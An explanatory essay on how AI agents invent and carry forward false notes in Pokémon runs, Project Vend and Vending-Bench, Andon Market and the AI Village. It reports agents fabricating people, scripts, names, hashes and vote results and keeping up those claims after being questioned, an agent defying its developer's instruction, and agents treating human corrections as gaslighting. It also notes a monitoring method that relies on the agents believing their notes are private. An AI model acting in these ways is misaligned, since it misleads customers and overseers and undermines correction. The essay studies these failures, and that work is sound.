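Fable 5's notes had a different problem. On turn 78 it wrote that it should collect an item called Oak's Parcel in the next city and bring it back. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, which a shop clerk handed over 141 turns later. The prompt had forbidden the model to use remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but the item's name can only have come from training. The note was accurate and useful, but someone reading the notes to learn what had happened so far could not have told it from one based on the screen.

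qingze then tried the same setup on Pokémon Crystal, which the model seemed to know in less detail. Fable 5 correctly worked out how the ledges on an early route worked and noted each failed attempt to get past them, but in 763 turns it never crossed the route. In a follow-up, qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, gave it a fan-made game with an unfamiliar map. Fable 5 kept a list of dead ends and a checklist of characters to question, and after 2,000 turns it had covered what a person would play in about an hour. These were single runs of different games, so they don't measure how much the model's training was worth. But Fable 5's notes in the unfamiliar games were careful, and its progress was still slow, which suggests that some of its speed in FireRed came from knowing the game already.

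## Gemini Plays Pokémon: false goals carried forward

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude finished Pokémon Red. It had no notebook, only summaries and a list of goals, and it sometimes pursued impossible goals. *Gemini 2.5* describes how misinformation about the game could get into the goals and summaries and keep Gemini fixed on something impossible or irrelevant. Google calls this "context poisoning" and says it could take a very long time to undo.

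### The search for Tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini still decided several times that it needed Tea, and according to Google it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

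Gemini got the idea of the Tea by mixing up two versions of the game that it knew from its training data. Nothing it had seen in Pokémon Blue supported the goal, so the Tea still counts as an invented detail. Claude Fable 5's note about Oak's Parcel also came from training rather than from the screen, but that note happened to be right.

Joel Zhang's harness could preserve a mistake like this in several places. If Gemini reasons that the guard wants Tea and makes finding it a goal, the goal stays in its context from then on, without the reasoning behind it. The next summary covers hours spent looking for Tea, so it will mention the search, and a later summary of that summary may well repeat it. Tea then appears both in Gemini's goals and in the account of what it has been doing. The two seem to confirm each other, although both come from one mistaken memory.

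These steps are a reconstruction from the design of the harness. Google treats Tea as one of many fixations that arose from goal-setting and from Guidance Gemini, the instance that reviewed Gemini's play. It describes context poisoning as an especially bad form of the same problem. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a commentary from June 2025, goes a little further and uses Tea as its example of a hallucination that reached the goal list. That reading is probably right, but neither source quotes the goal, says how long it stayed on the list, or explains how Gemini finally got past the guard.

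A false goal is also harder to question than a false statement. Gemini could check "The guard wants Tea" against what the guard says, but once the note is "Find Tea", the only question left is where to look. Each failed search then suggests that the Tea must be somewhere else, much as Claude still had more of Cerulean City's southern wall to try after each solid stretch.

Google's other example is a plan to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard blocking an entrance will have moved. A person might try this once, but Google says a poisoned context can make the model ignore common sense and repeat the same mistaken statement. It says context poisoning can also lead to the blackout strategy, which Claude had used at Mt. Moon.

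Gemini's long context may also have caused some of the repetition. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and considers such loops closely related to context poisoning. An agent that has searched for Tea for hours has a history full of that search, so Gemini might have kept searching for a while even if someone had deleted the goal.

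In one run, the same persistence helped Gemini beat the gym leader Misty. After losing to her, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon for a rematch. Google considers it impressive that Gemini generally stuck to its goals for as long as they took, even though it could change them at any time. A rule that made it abandon any goal after a day without progress might have ended this useful training along with the search for Tea.

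Google had an interest in presenting the run well. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised a Gemini win on stage at the company's developer conference, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*. Google therefore had little reason to exaggerate the failures, which makes its account of them more believable. But Google gives no count of false goals, so the Tea case may be typical or just unusually memorable.

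### Training errors and misread screens

Some of Claude's early false entries came from misreading the screen, such as when it mistook an ordinary house for the Pokémon Center. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had trouble with the Game Boy's graphics, so Zhang's harness read the necessary information from the game's memory and gave it to Gemini as text. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well as before. Misread screens therefore probably caused few of Gemini's false goals.

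The two kinds of error need different remedies. Claude found out that the house was not the Pokémon Center by trying to go in. Gemini could read every screen in Pokémon Blue correctly and still find nothing that ruled out Tea, because the game never mentions it. Zhang's harness also listed Gemini's inventory, which can't have included Tea, but an agent still looking for an item would expect not to have it. Gemini could have disproved the goal most quickly by offering the guard a different drink.

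A second instance of the model is also less likely to catch an error that comes from training. Guidance Gemini had the same training as the Gemini that was playing, so it could make the same mix-up independently. Even an instance that had never seen the goal list might have recommended Tea.

In the second run, Gemini was prompted to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Google thinks this at least partly worked, since Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. Google also suspects the instruction kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

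### From 813 hours to 406

The first run began on 28 March 2025 and took 813 hours. The second began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, about half as long, even though Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor dungeon that Google calls probably the most challenging in the game. In the Safari Zone, where a player has only 500 steps per visit, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second.

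Zhang built much of the harness during the first run, while the second run used the finished version from the start. The second run also used the new-player prompt and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because all of this changed at once, the shorter time doesn't show that Gemini's goals or summaries had become more accurate. The choice of model did matter, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths in the same harness.

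### What the map and the helper agents did

The harness filled in the map for Gemini, and the prompt included an instruction to explore, so the blank areas showed Gemini where to go next. Claude had nothing like this when it searched the southern wall in Cerulean. If one of Gemini's summaries wrongly reported a gap in a wall, the map could show that the wall was solid. Gemini could also follow the map without relying on the summary. In both cases a viewer would see Gemini find its way, so its progress through mazes is weak evidence of how accurate its summaries were.

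The third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout shows how much a helper agent could take over. Arrows on the ground there send the player sliding. An item and the correct staircase appear to be close by to the south, but the player can reach them only by a long detour. Google found that Gemini had particular trouble with such layouts. Zhang eventually told Gemini directly to stay on the floor and solve the maze, but according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, it refused and left.

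On 14 April, Zhang added the pathfinder, another instance of Gemini with a narrower prompt. It worked out a whole route by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning and checked the result against the map. It solved the maze in one attempt. The pathfinder could plan routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150.

A commenter under the April comparison pointed out that this also helped with memory, because an agent that spends a long time in a maze forgets what it had planned to do afterwards. Claude's navigation tool could only reach places on the visible screen, whereas Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map in one or two turns if Gemini had already explored the way. On a shorter trip, the agent writes fewer summaries, so it has fewer chances to lose track of its original purpose.

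The other helper agent solved boulder puzzles. Zhang added it in Victory Road after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there and was progressing slowly on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such helper, later spent months in the same cave.

Neither helper was designed to check Gemini's goals. If Gemini decided to look for Tea in the wrong building, the pathfinder could still plan a perfect route there. The helpers also ran only when Gemini called them. When Gemini's team was badly hurt, its reasoning kept returning to healing or escaping, and it sometimes stopped using the pathfinder for long stretches. Google calls this state "panic", and viewers of the stream learned to recognise it.

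### The developer's interventions

Zhang also corrected some problems himself during the first run. He noticed, for example, that Gemini was hallucinating when it planned routes between maps, so he edited the prompt to discourage such plans. Without that edit, the goals and summaries would probably have contained more false statements. The Decoder, a news site, reports that he also limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches.

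Zhang denied on his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that this was cheating. He wrote that he had given Gemini only one specific hint, to talk to a certain character twice because of a bug in the game, and that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. This is a reasonable defence of the win, but it is unclear how long Gemini's false beliefs would have lasted if nobody had been improving the harness.

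The second run is better evidence on that point. Zhang promised not to step in unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and said he might wait weeks before deciding that it was. Google describes the run as fully autonomous but doesn't say how often context poisoning occurred.

### Later Gemini models

In late 2025, Zhang had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished it in 17 days, including an optional battle against a hidden boss, while 2.5 Pro had won only four badges. The article also says Gemini 3 Pro used screenshots to make corrections. If so, it used a source of information that 2.5 Pro had barely been able to use. However, each model had only one run.

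The prompt again told the model to rely on its observations, not its training data. Zhang used a puzzle with switches and shutters that Gemini 3 Pro had struggled with to check whether this worked. When he asked the model about the puzzle in a separate chat, it usually gave the right solution, so he concluded that the prompt could mask the model's knowledge. Readers quote this result in *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a discussion started by the user alphabetting.

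One reader objected that the model might only be role-playing ignorance. Another proposed changing the solution in the game's code to see what the model would do. A prompt like this may keep items like Tea out of an agent's notes, but it may also lead the agent to write that it doesn't know a solution when it does.

Gemini also won with less help in early 2026, when it finished Pokémon Blue in a harness that *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes as comparable to Claude's. The harness had no minimap, no ready-made agents for finding paths or solving boulder puzzles, and no advance information about which tiles were walkable, though Gemini could still write Python scripts to find paths. Without the minimap, Gemini presumably had to record more for itself, which would make its notes from this run more revealing than those from 2025. But the article doesn't describe the notes,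 the version of Gemini or how long the run took, and its author found only one public record of the run in a quick search.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Gemini 3 Pro completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours. This is less than half the time it took in Crystal, so it was presumably a different run. In the paper's competition, which covered the opening of Pokémon Emerald, no leading model made real progress without a sophisticated harness.

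In October 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon beat Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build what they need. They started from scratch and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours, without human help or game modifications (Leong, 2026, *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*). The agents shared tips, threats and mistakes with one another (Dent, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*). Sharing can keep one agent from repeating another's mistake, but a false tip can mislead all four.

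## Project Vend: invented details in a shopkeeper's records

The agent in Project Vend dealt with real customers, and some of the details it invented reached them before anyone checked, whereas a Pokémon agent that writes a false note mostly wastes its own time.

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes part of the prompt, in which Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It talked to its customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack, and paid Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge.

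The shop lost money. Most of the mistakes Anthropic describes were poor business decisions. For example, Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. In a few cases, however, it invented people, events and accounts.

### What Claudius said and what it wrote down

Claudius took payments through the app Venmo, but for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say whether this account was in Claudius's notes. If it was, Claudius could have copied the false details from there each time. It could also have copied them from earlier messages still in its context window, or made them up again for each customer.

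Most of the inventions Anthropic reports from that spring were things Claudius said to people. The company describes only one false entry in Claudius's notes, which recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team. Unlike a false statement, which can disappear once the conversation moves on, a false entry stays available for the agent to read weeks later. The security entry came at the end of two strange days that are needed to understand it.

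### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When an actual employee pointed this out, Claudius turned hostile and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it said it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From then on, Claudius wrote as if it were human.

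On the morning of 1 April, Claudius announced that it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. It reacted with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic security.

Claudius eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as a joke. No meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave the baffled employees the joke as its explanation, stopped claiming to be a person, and went back to running the shop.

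### How the invented meeting ended the episode

By that morning, Claudius had described itself in messages as someone who signed contracts and wore a tie, while its prompt described it as a digital agent and its customers agreed with the prompt. The invented meeting explained the contradiction. In that story, someone had made Claudius believe it was human as a joke, and the joke was now over. Claudius could then return to work without having to explain its claims any other way.

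Kozobarich saw agents in the AI Village similarly fill a gap in their history with a plausible story. In Claudius's case, the gap may have been a missing reply from security. Its email tool could not send real emails, so security presumably never answered, and Claudius made up an answer in its note.

The entry was inaccurate and did not match the record. It probably helped Claudius return to normal, since Claudius repeated the story and then behaved normally, but noticing the date may have been enough on its own. Anthropic says it is not entirely clear how Claudius recovered. Anthropic published no written reasoning from the moment of the entry, so there is no good evidence on whether Claudius was sincere.

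This false entry seems to have helped the agent recover, unlike those in Claude's Pokémon runs, which kept the agent stuck. But anyone who relied on the notes to find out what had happened would wrongly believe that someone had tampered with the shopkeeper and that Anthropic's security team knew about it.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. Parts of the setup misled Claudius. Its instructions said it was communicating by email when its messages were going through Slack, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent. Anthropic says Claudius discovered some of these deceptions. This may have given it reason to doubt its other instructions, perhaps including the line that calls it a digital agent, but that is only a guess and does not explain why Claudius invented Sarah.

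### The discounts that came back

Claudius also failed to stick to a decision. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may have forgotten the plan, or it may have remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked for a discount. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. We can't tell which of the two happened without knowing whether the plan was in the notes, or whether Claudius read them before it offered the next discount.

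### Breakdowns in the simulated shop

Andon Labs had already seen agents come to believe things that weren't true in Vending-Bench, a simulation it published in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up products, emails orders to wholesalers whose replies are written by another model, and tells a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

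Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in one run Sonnet sold nothing, and like many of the other breakdowns, this one began with a delivery. On the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, Sonnet assumed the goods had arrived, although they could arrive later in the day, and told the sub-agent to stock them. The sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

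Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits were not to blame by comparing, for each of nine models, the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token window filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped an average of 86 days before its window was full.

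This is good evidence that something besides the growing amount of text confused the agents. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, which starts only once the window is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, three of them within a week, so forgetting may have contributed in those cases. It is less likely to be the main cause, because in a smaller experiment Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. The agents with little memory also used the note-taking tools about as often as those with more. The person, by contrast, used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, details that are easy to lose and could cause problems if wrong.

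Andon Labs has since extended the simulation. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper presenting a newer vending benchmark, describes Vending-Bench 2 as covering a simulated year, with an Arena version in which several agents compete.

### Inventions on other vending machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines at AI companies and related businesses and used six models to run them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the agents sometimes gave customers false information, such as the wrong status for a special order. This could happen when the correct information no longer fitted in the context window, or when the agent failed to check with a tool. The agent usually apologised once someone corrected it.

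In other cases the agent kept defending what it had invented. One running on GPT-5 said it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve, but it had no such script. When Axel Backlund of Andon Labs questioned the claim, the agent gave the script's name and listed its inputs. Even after Backlund threatened to shut it down, the agent promised only to stop using the script and never admitted inventing it.

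An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, told Lukas Petersson that a pricing and finance team reviewed its prices. When Petersson asked for the team members' names, the agent noted in its written reasoning that it had none and that it must "not fabricate real names". It then picked four names and presented them as members of the team. The contradiction between its reasoning and its answer is strong evidence that the agent was insincere.

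These were statements to people, not notes. But Andon Labs also gave its agents a place for notes, told them that nobody else could read it, and monitored the notes to expose the agents' goals and reasoning. An agent that believes its notes are private has less reason to write them for an audience, so they may be better evidence of its sincerity than its messages are. However, the method relies on deceiving the agent and will stop working if the agent finds out.

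Andon Labs handled customer refunds by hand, and on one occasion its staff were slow to respond to requests. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent acting as chief executive described the delay as a "nuclear" payment crisis and, according to Andon Labs, created many practically meaningless notes and tasks about it. Such notes can be harmful even when they contain no invented events, because they take up space and can keep the agent in a state of alarm when it rereads them.

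### What phase two changed

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase, with three changes that bear directly on the shop's records.

Claudius received a customer relationship management (CRM) system, software for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. It could also now always see what it had paid for each item in stock, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these required procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory, since a checklist preserves what a business has learned from past mistakes.

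The three changes help in different ways. When the cost is always on display, the agent doesn't have to remember to look it up, much as the map in Gemini's harness was always available to correct a mistaken summary. A required check addresses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit in Vending-Bench of keeping records and never consulting them. The CRM gives each fact a fixed place where the agent can find it and a person can audit it, but it can't guarantee that the fact is true. If Claudius had entered its invented meeting with security in a CRM, the entry would have looked as official as any other.

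Claudius also got a tool for setting reminders, something that agents in the AI Village later built for themselves along with scripts.

The results were much better. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the improvement can't be credited to the new records alone, because Anthropic had also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It had rewritten the instructions, given Claudius a web browser, and let it collect payment before placing an order. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout and says there is no clean boundary between the phases.

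Anthropic also put Claudius under a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. This probably did little good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, a weakness that Claude's critic and Guidance Gemini also had. Some nights Cash and Claudius drifted into congratulating each other about "eternal transcendence", and in one message Claudius counted 27 notes on their "ultimate journey".

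Better records also did not protect Claudius from false information from customers. While employees were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. It then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's human overseers had to take back control. If Claudius had written down the reported votes, its notes could have been wrong even if they accurately recorded what it was told.

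### Andon Market and the forgotten handbook

In April 2026, Andon Labs went on to open Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026).

Luna had trouble with its records almost immediately. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* says that the shop stayed closed for three days because Luna failed to schedule staff. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease, which only a human could legally do. Its voice system may have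 caused these errors. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna spoke through a cheaper Gemini model that was more prone to confusion than the Claude model it used for text.

The best-documented failure involves an employee handbook that Luna wrote. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna evidently used the handbook for a while, since PYMNTS reports that it added stricter phone rules after seeing an employee use a phone during a slow hour. Then one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17.

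In its own account, published on 14 August 2026, Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory" (Barmann, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026). But when the company asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook, Luna found it. The text had evidently dropped out of Luna's context but survived in storage, so Luna had failed to retrieve a sound note. Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*.

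Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna's response after finding the handbook. Luna proposed a documented verbal warning, milder than the written warning in the policy, because there was "no prior formal step on file". Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the history and recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs carried it out.

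Sources disagree about those earlier conversations. The Next Web says that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, which would mean it had lost track of its own warnings as well as its own rules. Mint says that Luna had issued no warning, in which case people at Andon Labs presumably held the conversations and Luna's file never included them. In both versions, Luna relied on an incomplete file to choose the penalty.

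Luna could keep a careful record of a serious problem. When the same employee left the shop unattended, it logged the time on the front-door camera and described the open door and the lit sign. It may therefore have tolerated lateness as much out of leniency as because of poor memory. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, an agent running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, had together approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

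An outdated model was not to blame either, since Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, says that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. The Next Web says that Luna ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which PYMNTS also reported when describing the shop's early period.

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each, and four of them recommended dismissal every time. It also replayed Luna's next decision, whether to hire a replacement despite several warning signs. The models recommended hiring in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's conduct, they recommended checking references first in 18 of 21. This is close to replaying a decision with and without a note, although people supplied the reminder.

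The effect did not last. Luna failed to reach any of the candidate's references but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. It also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally made a successful reference check a condition of the job, and the candidate was not hired.

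## AI Village: the contact list that never existed

In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Although each agent had its own memory and computer, the other three did not catch the mistake and came to treat the list as real.

### What the Village is for

AI Digest runs the Village to observe behavior that standard tests miss, such as how agents handle vague goals and whether they make things up. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs" because they show that agents can behave in a certain way but not how often they do. Between April and December 2025, 19 models pursued 16 goals.

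The Village began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. New models from the leading companies join as they come out, and agents rarely leave. By June 2026, more than 15 agents were running for four hours a day, according to Binksmith. Kozobarich, apparently writing later, reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day. In the first months, human visitors could also write in the group chat. Some helped the agents, while others encouraged them to look at pictures of cats.

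### An imaginary budget and an empty file

In May 2025 the agents chose their own goal, to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. After some early model changes, the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had stayed for only a few days, had announced that the draft story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. One of the organisers warned it that making things up would confuse the other agents.

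AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* is the main account of what followed. o3 took charge of finding a venue and invented a budget for it. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. Some retellings mistakenly give that figure as o3's budget. AI Digest doesn't say how much money o3 thought it had. o3 also claimed to have a phone for calling venues.

Then o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list, for no apparent reason, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one and named it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.

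All four agents then tried to recover the contacts. They kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. AI Digest's day-by-day summary, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A computer calculates a hash from a file's contents, so o3 must have invented these too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. The summary describes the agents discussing the list by 3 June, earlier than the recap implies.

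Some of the agents eventually built substitute lists, but none contained 93 people expecting to hear about a story. Opus went through its mailbox and listed the agents and the Village help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 later included some San Francisco media outlets.

After four days the agents accepted that there had never been a list. AI Digest does not say what changed their minds. On 13 June an organiser corrected a similar belief, that the agents had lost responses to their signup form. He told them that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss and that they had all then recorded it in their memories. Three days later Opus opened the form and found eight genuine signups that nobody had noticed. The event took place in a park on 18 June, and 23 people came.

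Tekofsky says the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The Village ran for two hours a day, so four days is about eight hours, a sixth of the 48 hours it ran for this goal. Four agents would together have spent at least 32 hours. The true total may be lower, because the figure seems to measure how long the search lasted, and the agents may have done other things during that time.

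### How one message came to look like several pieces of evidence

AI Digest doesn't quote the agents' memories from those days, so the details of how the belief spread are partly guesswork. On the second day of the search, Gemini could have found o3's mention of the list in the chat, a file with a matching name, and Sonnet and Opus both trying to recover the contacts. If Gemini had recorded any of this at its last consolidation, its own memory also mentioned the list.

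All of this apparent evidence came from o3's one message. The other agents would have repeated o3's claim whether or not the list existed, so their repeating it did not make the list any more likely to exist. An agent could have noticed this only if its notes recorded where each claim came from, as in "o3 says there is a list".

The empty file should have counted as evidence that the list didn't exist. But a file with "Export" and "93" in its name looks like the remains of a failed export. Sonnet had made it, and if its notes later recorded only that the file existed, Sonnet could have mistaken its own file for confirmation of o3's claim.

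The belief that someone had lost the list was also hard to disprove. It explained both why the agents remembered a list and why they couldn't find it. As with Gemini's search for Tea, each failed search was a reason to look somewhere else. The people who corrected the agents were right, but visitors to the chat had misled the agents before, so they had some reason not to believe everything a human told them.

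The agents rarely questioned one another's requests. According to *o3*, AI Digest's profile of the agent, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests o3 made in the Village and carried out 71%. o3 agreed just as readily, accepting all 51 requests it received. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading belief in the list.

Yet Sonnet caught o3 making something up another time while they were planning the event. Human visitors wanted a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Sonnet looked at the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, and o3 stepped down. Sonnet could check that claim against the votes, but it had no original contact list to compare with o3's earlier claim, and the only file with the right name was one that Sonnet had made.

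Gemini, by contrast, made real illustrations for the story but later forgot about them. It had emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it, and the organisers found the pictures on its computer after the event. AI Digest says it is still exploring why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't. One possible reason is that the contact list kept coming up in the chat as an unfinished task, while Gemini emailed the picture only once.

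### o3's placeholders

The list may have come from a habit that Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, calls "placeholder expansion". When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it made up something plausible, then later forgot that the data was fake and treated it as real.

In one test, the team gave o3 a fresh memory and asked it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up name and password. This does no harm as long as its notes say that the name is a placeholder. But if o3 leaves out that detail when it shortens its memory, it will later read that it has an account. o3 might write the shorter note in good faith, but the note would still be false. When agents with fresh memories had to build personal websites, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe. It was still making things up while Tekofsky was writing the article, creating "synthetic" data after failing to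 find the real data.

The Village team compared how often o3 and the other models invented placeholder data and later treated it as real. Tekofsky reports that o3 did so "a lot" and that none of the other agents had the habit. She gives no counts and doesn't explain how the team made the comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear. The other agents also made things up. Claude agents, for example, put false claims in their emails to charities, but those claims didn't start out as placeholders.

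The Village had only one instance of o3, but its odd habits probably did not come from that instance's accumulated memory, because o3 invented the Twitter details and Alex Doe when its memory was fresh. Whether the contact list began as a placeholder is less certain. An agent trying to fill a 100-person event would want a list of 93 people, but nobody has published any reasoning in which o3 decides to make one up. Tekofsky had not caught o3 stating an intention to lie, though she found its false claims suspiciously convenient, since they often put o3 in charge.

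During a week when the agents gave each other "therapy", o3 said it wanted its teammates to ask whether anyone else could reproduce a problem it reported. The request was sensible, but o3 kept inventing things. AI Digest removed it at the end of November 2025, after it had, according to Tekofsky, repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget by the time she reviewed the year.

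o3's final memory file says that it had worked in the Village for 241 days. That was the age of the Village, which o3 had joined on day 15.

### The correction that agents called gaslighting

In another case Kozobarich describes, agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. They had logs of the search and of their discussions about whether the document was real, but Kozobarich points out that these proved only that they had searched.

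This was probably not the contact list incident. That search lasted four days, and people corrected the agents during it, and the agents eventually agreed. None of AI Digest's accounts of the list mentions gaslighting.

A closer match is a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix", which o3 searched for in August 2025. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* says that o3 spent hours going through its browser history, then asked the help desk to recover the sheet. The organisers replied that it had "never existed". o3 then created a new sheet, with "Reconstructed" in its title, for the team to fill in from memory. But this search also lasted more than a day, and AI Digest doesn't mention gaslighting here either, so Kozobarich may be describing a third incident.

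The organisers may have been partly wrong about the spreadsheet. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that o3 "created an environment matrix" on 15 August, the date of the document it later tried to find, to record which browsers the agents were using. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote this summary, and may have taken o3's word for it. Alternatively, o3 could have posted the matrix in the chat without saving it as a spreadsheet, in which case it was remembering something real, but the organisers were still right that there was no file to recover.

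A second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which the organisers ran in a different harness, later wrote a history of the Village that praised the agents who had rejected the correction. It called the incident "a formative moment in village history" and wrote that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so if the incident happened that summer, this instance had not been there and would have had to rely on what other agents had written.

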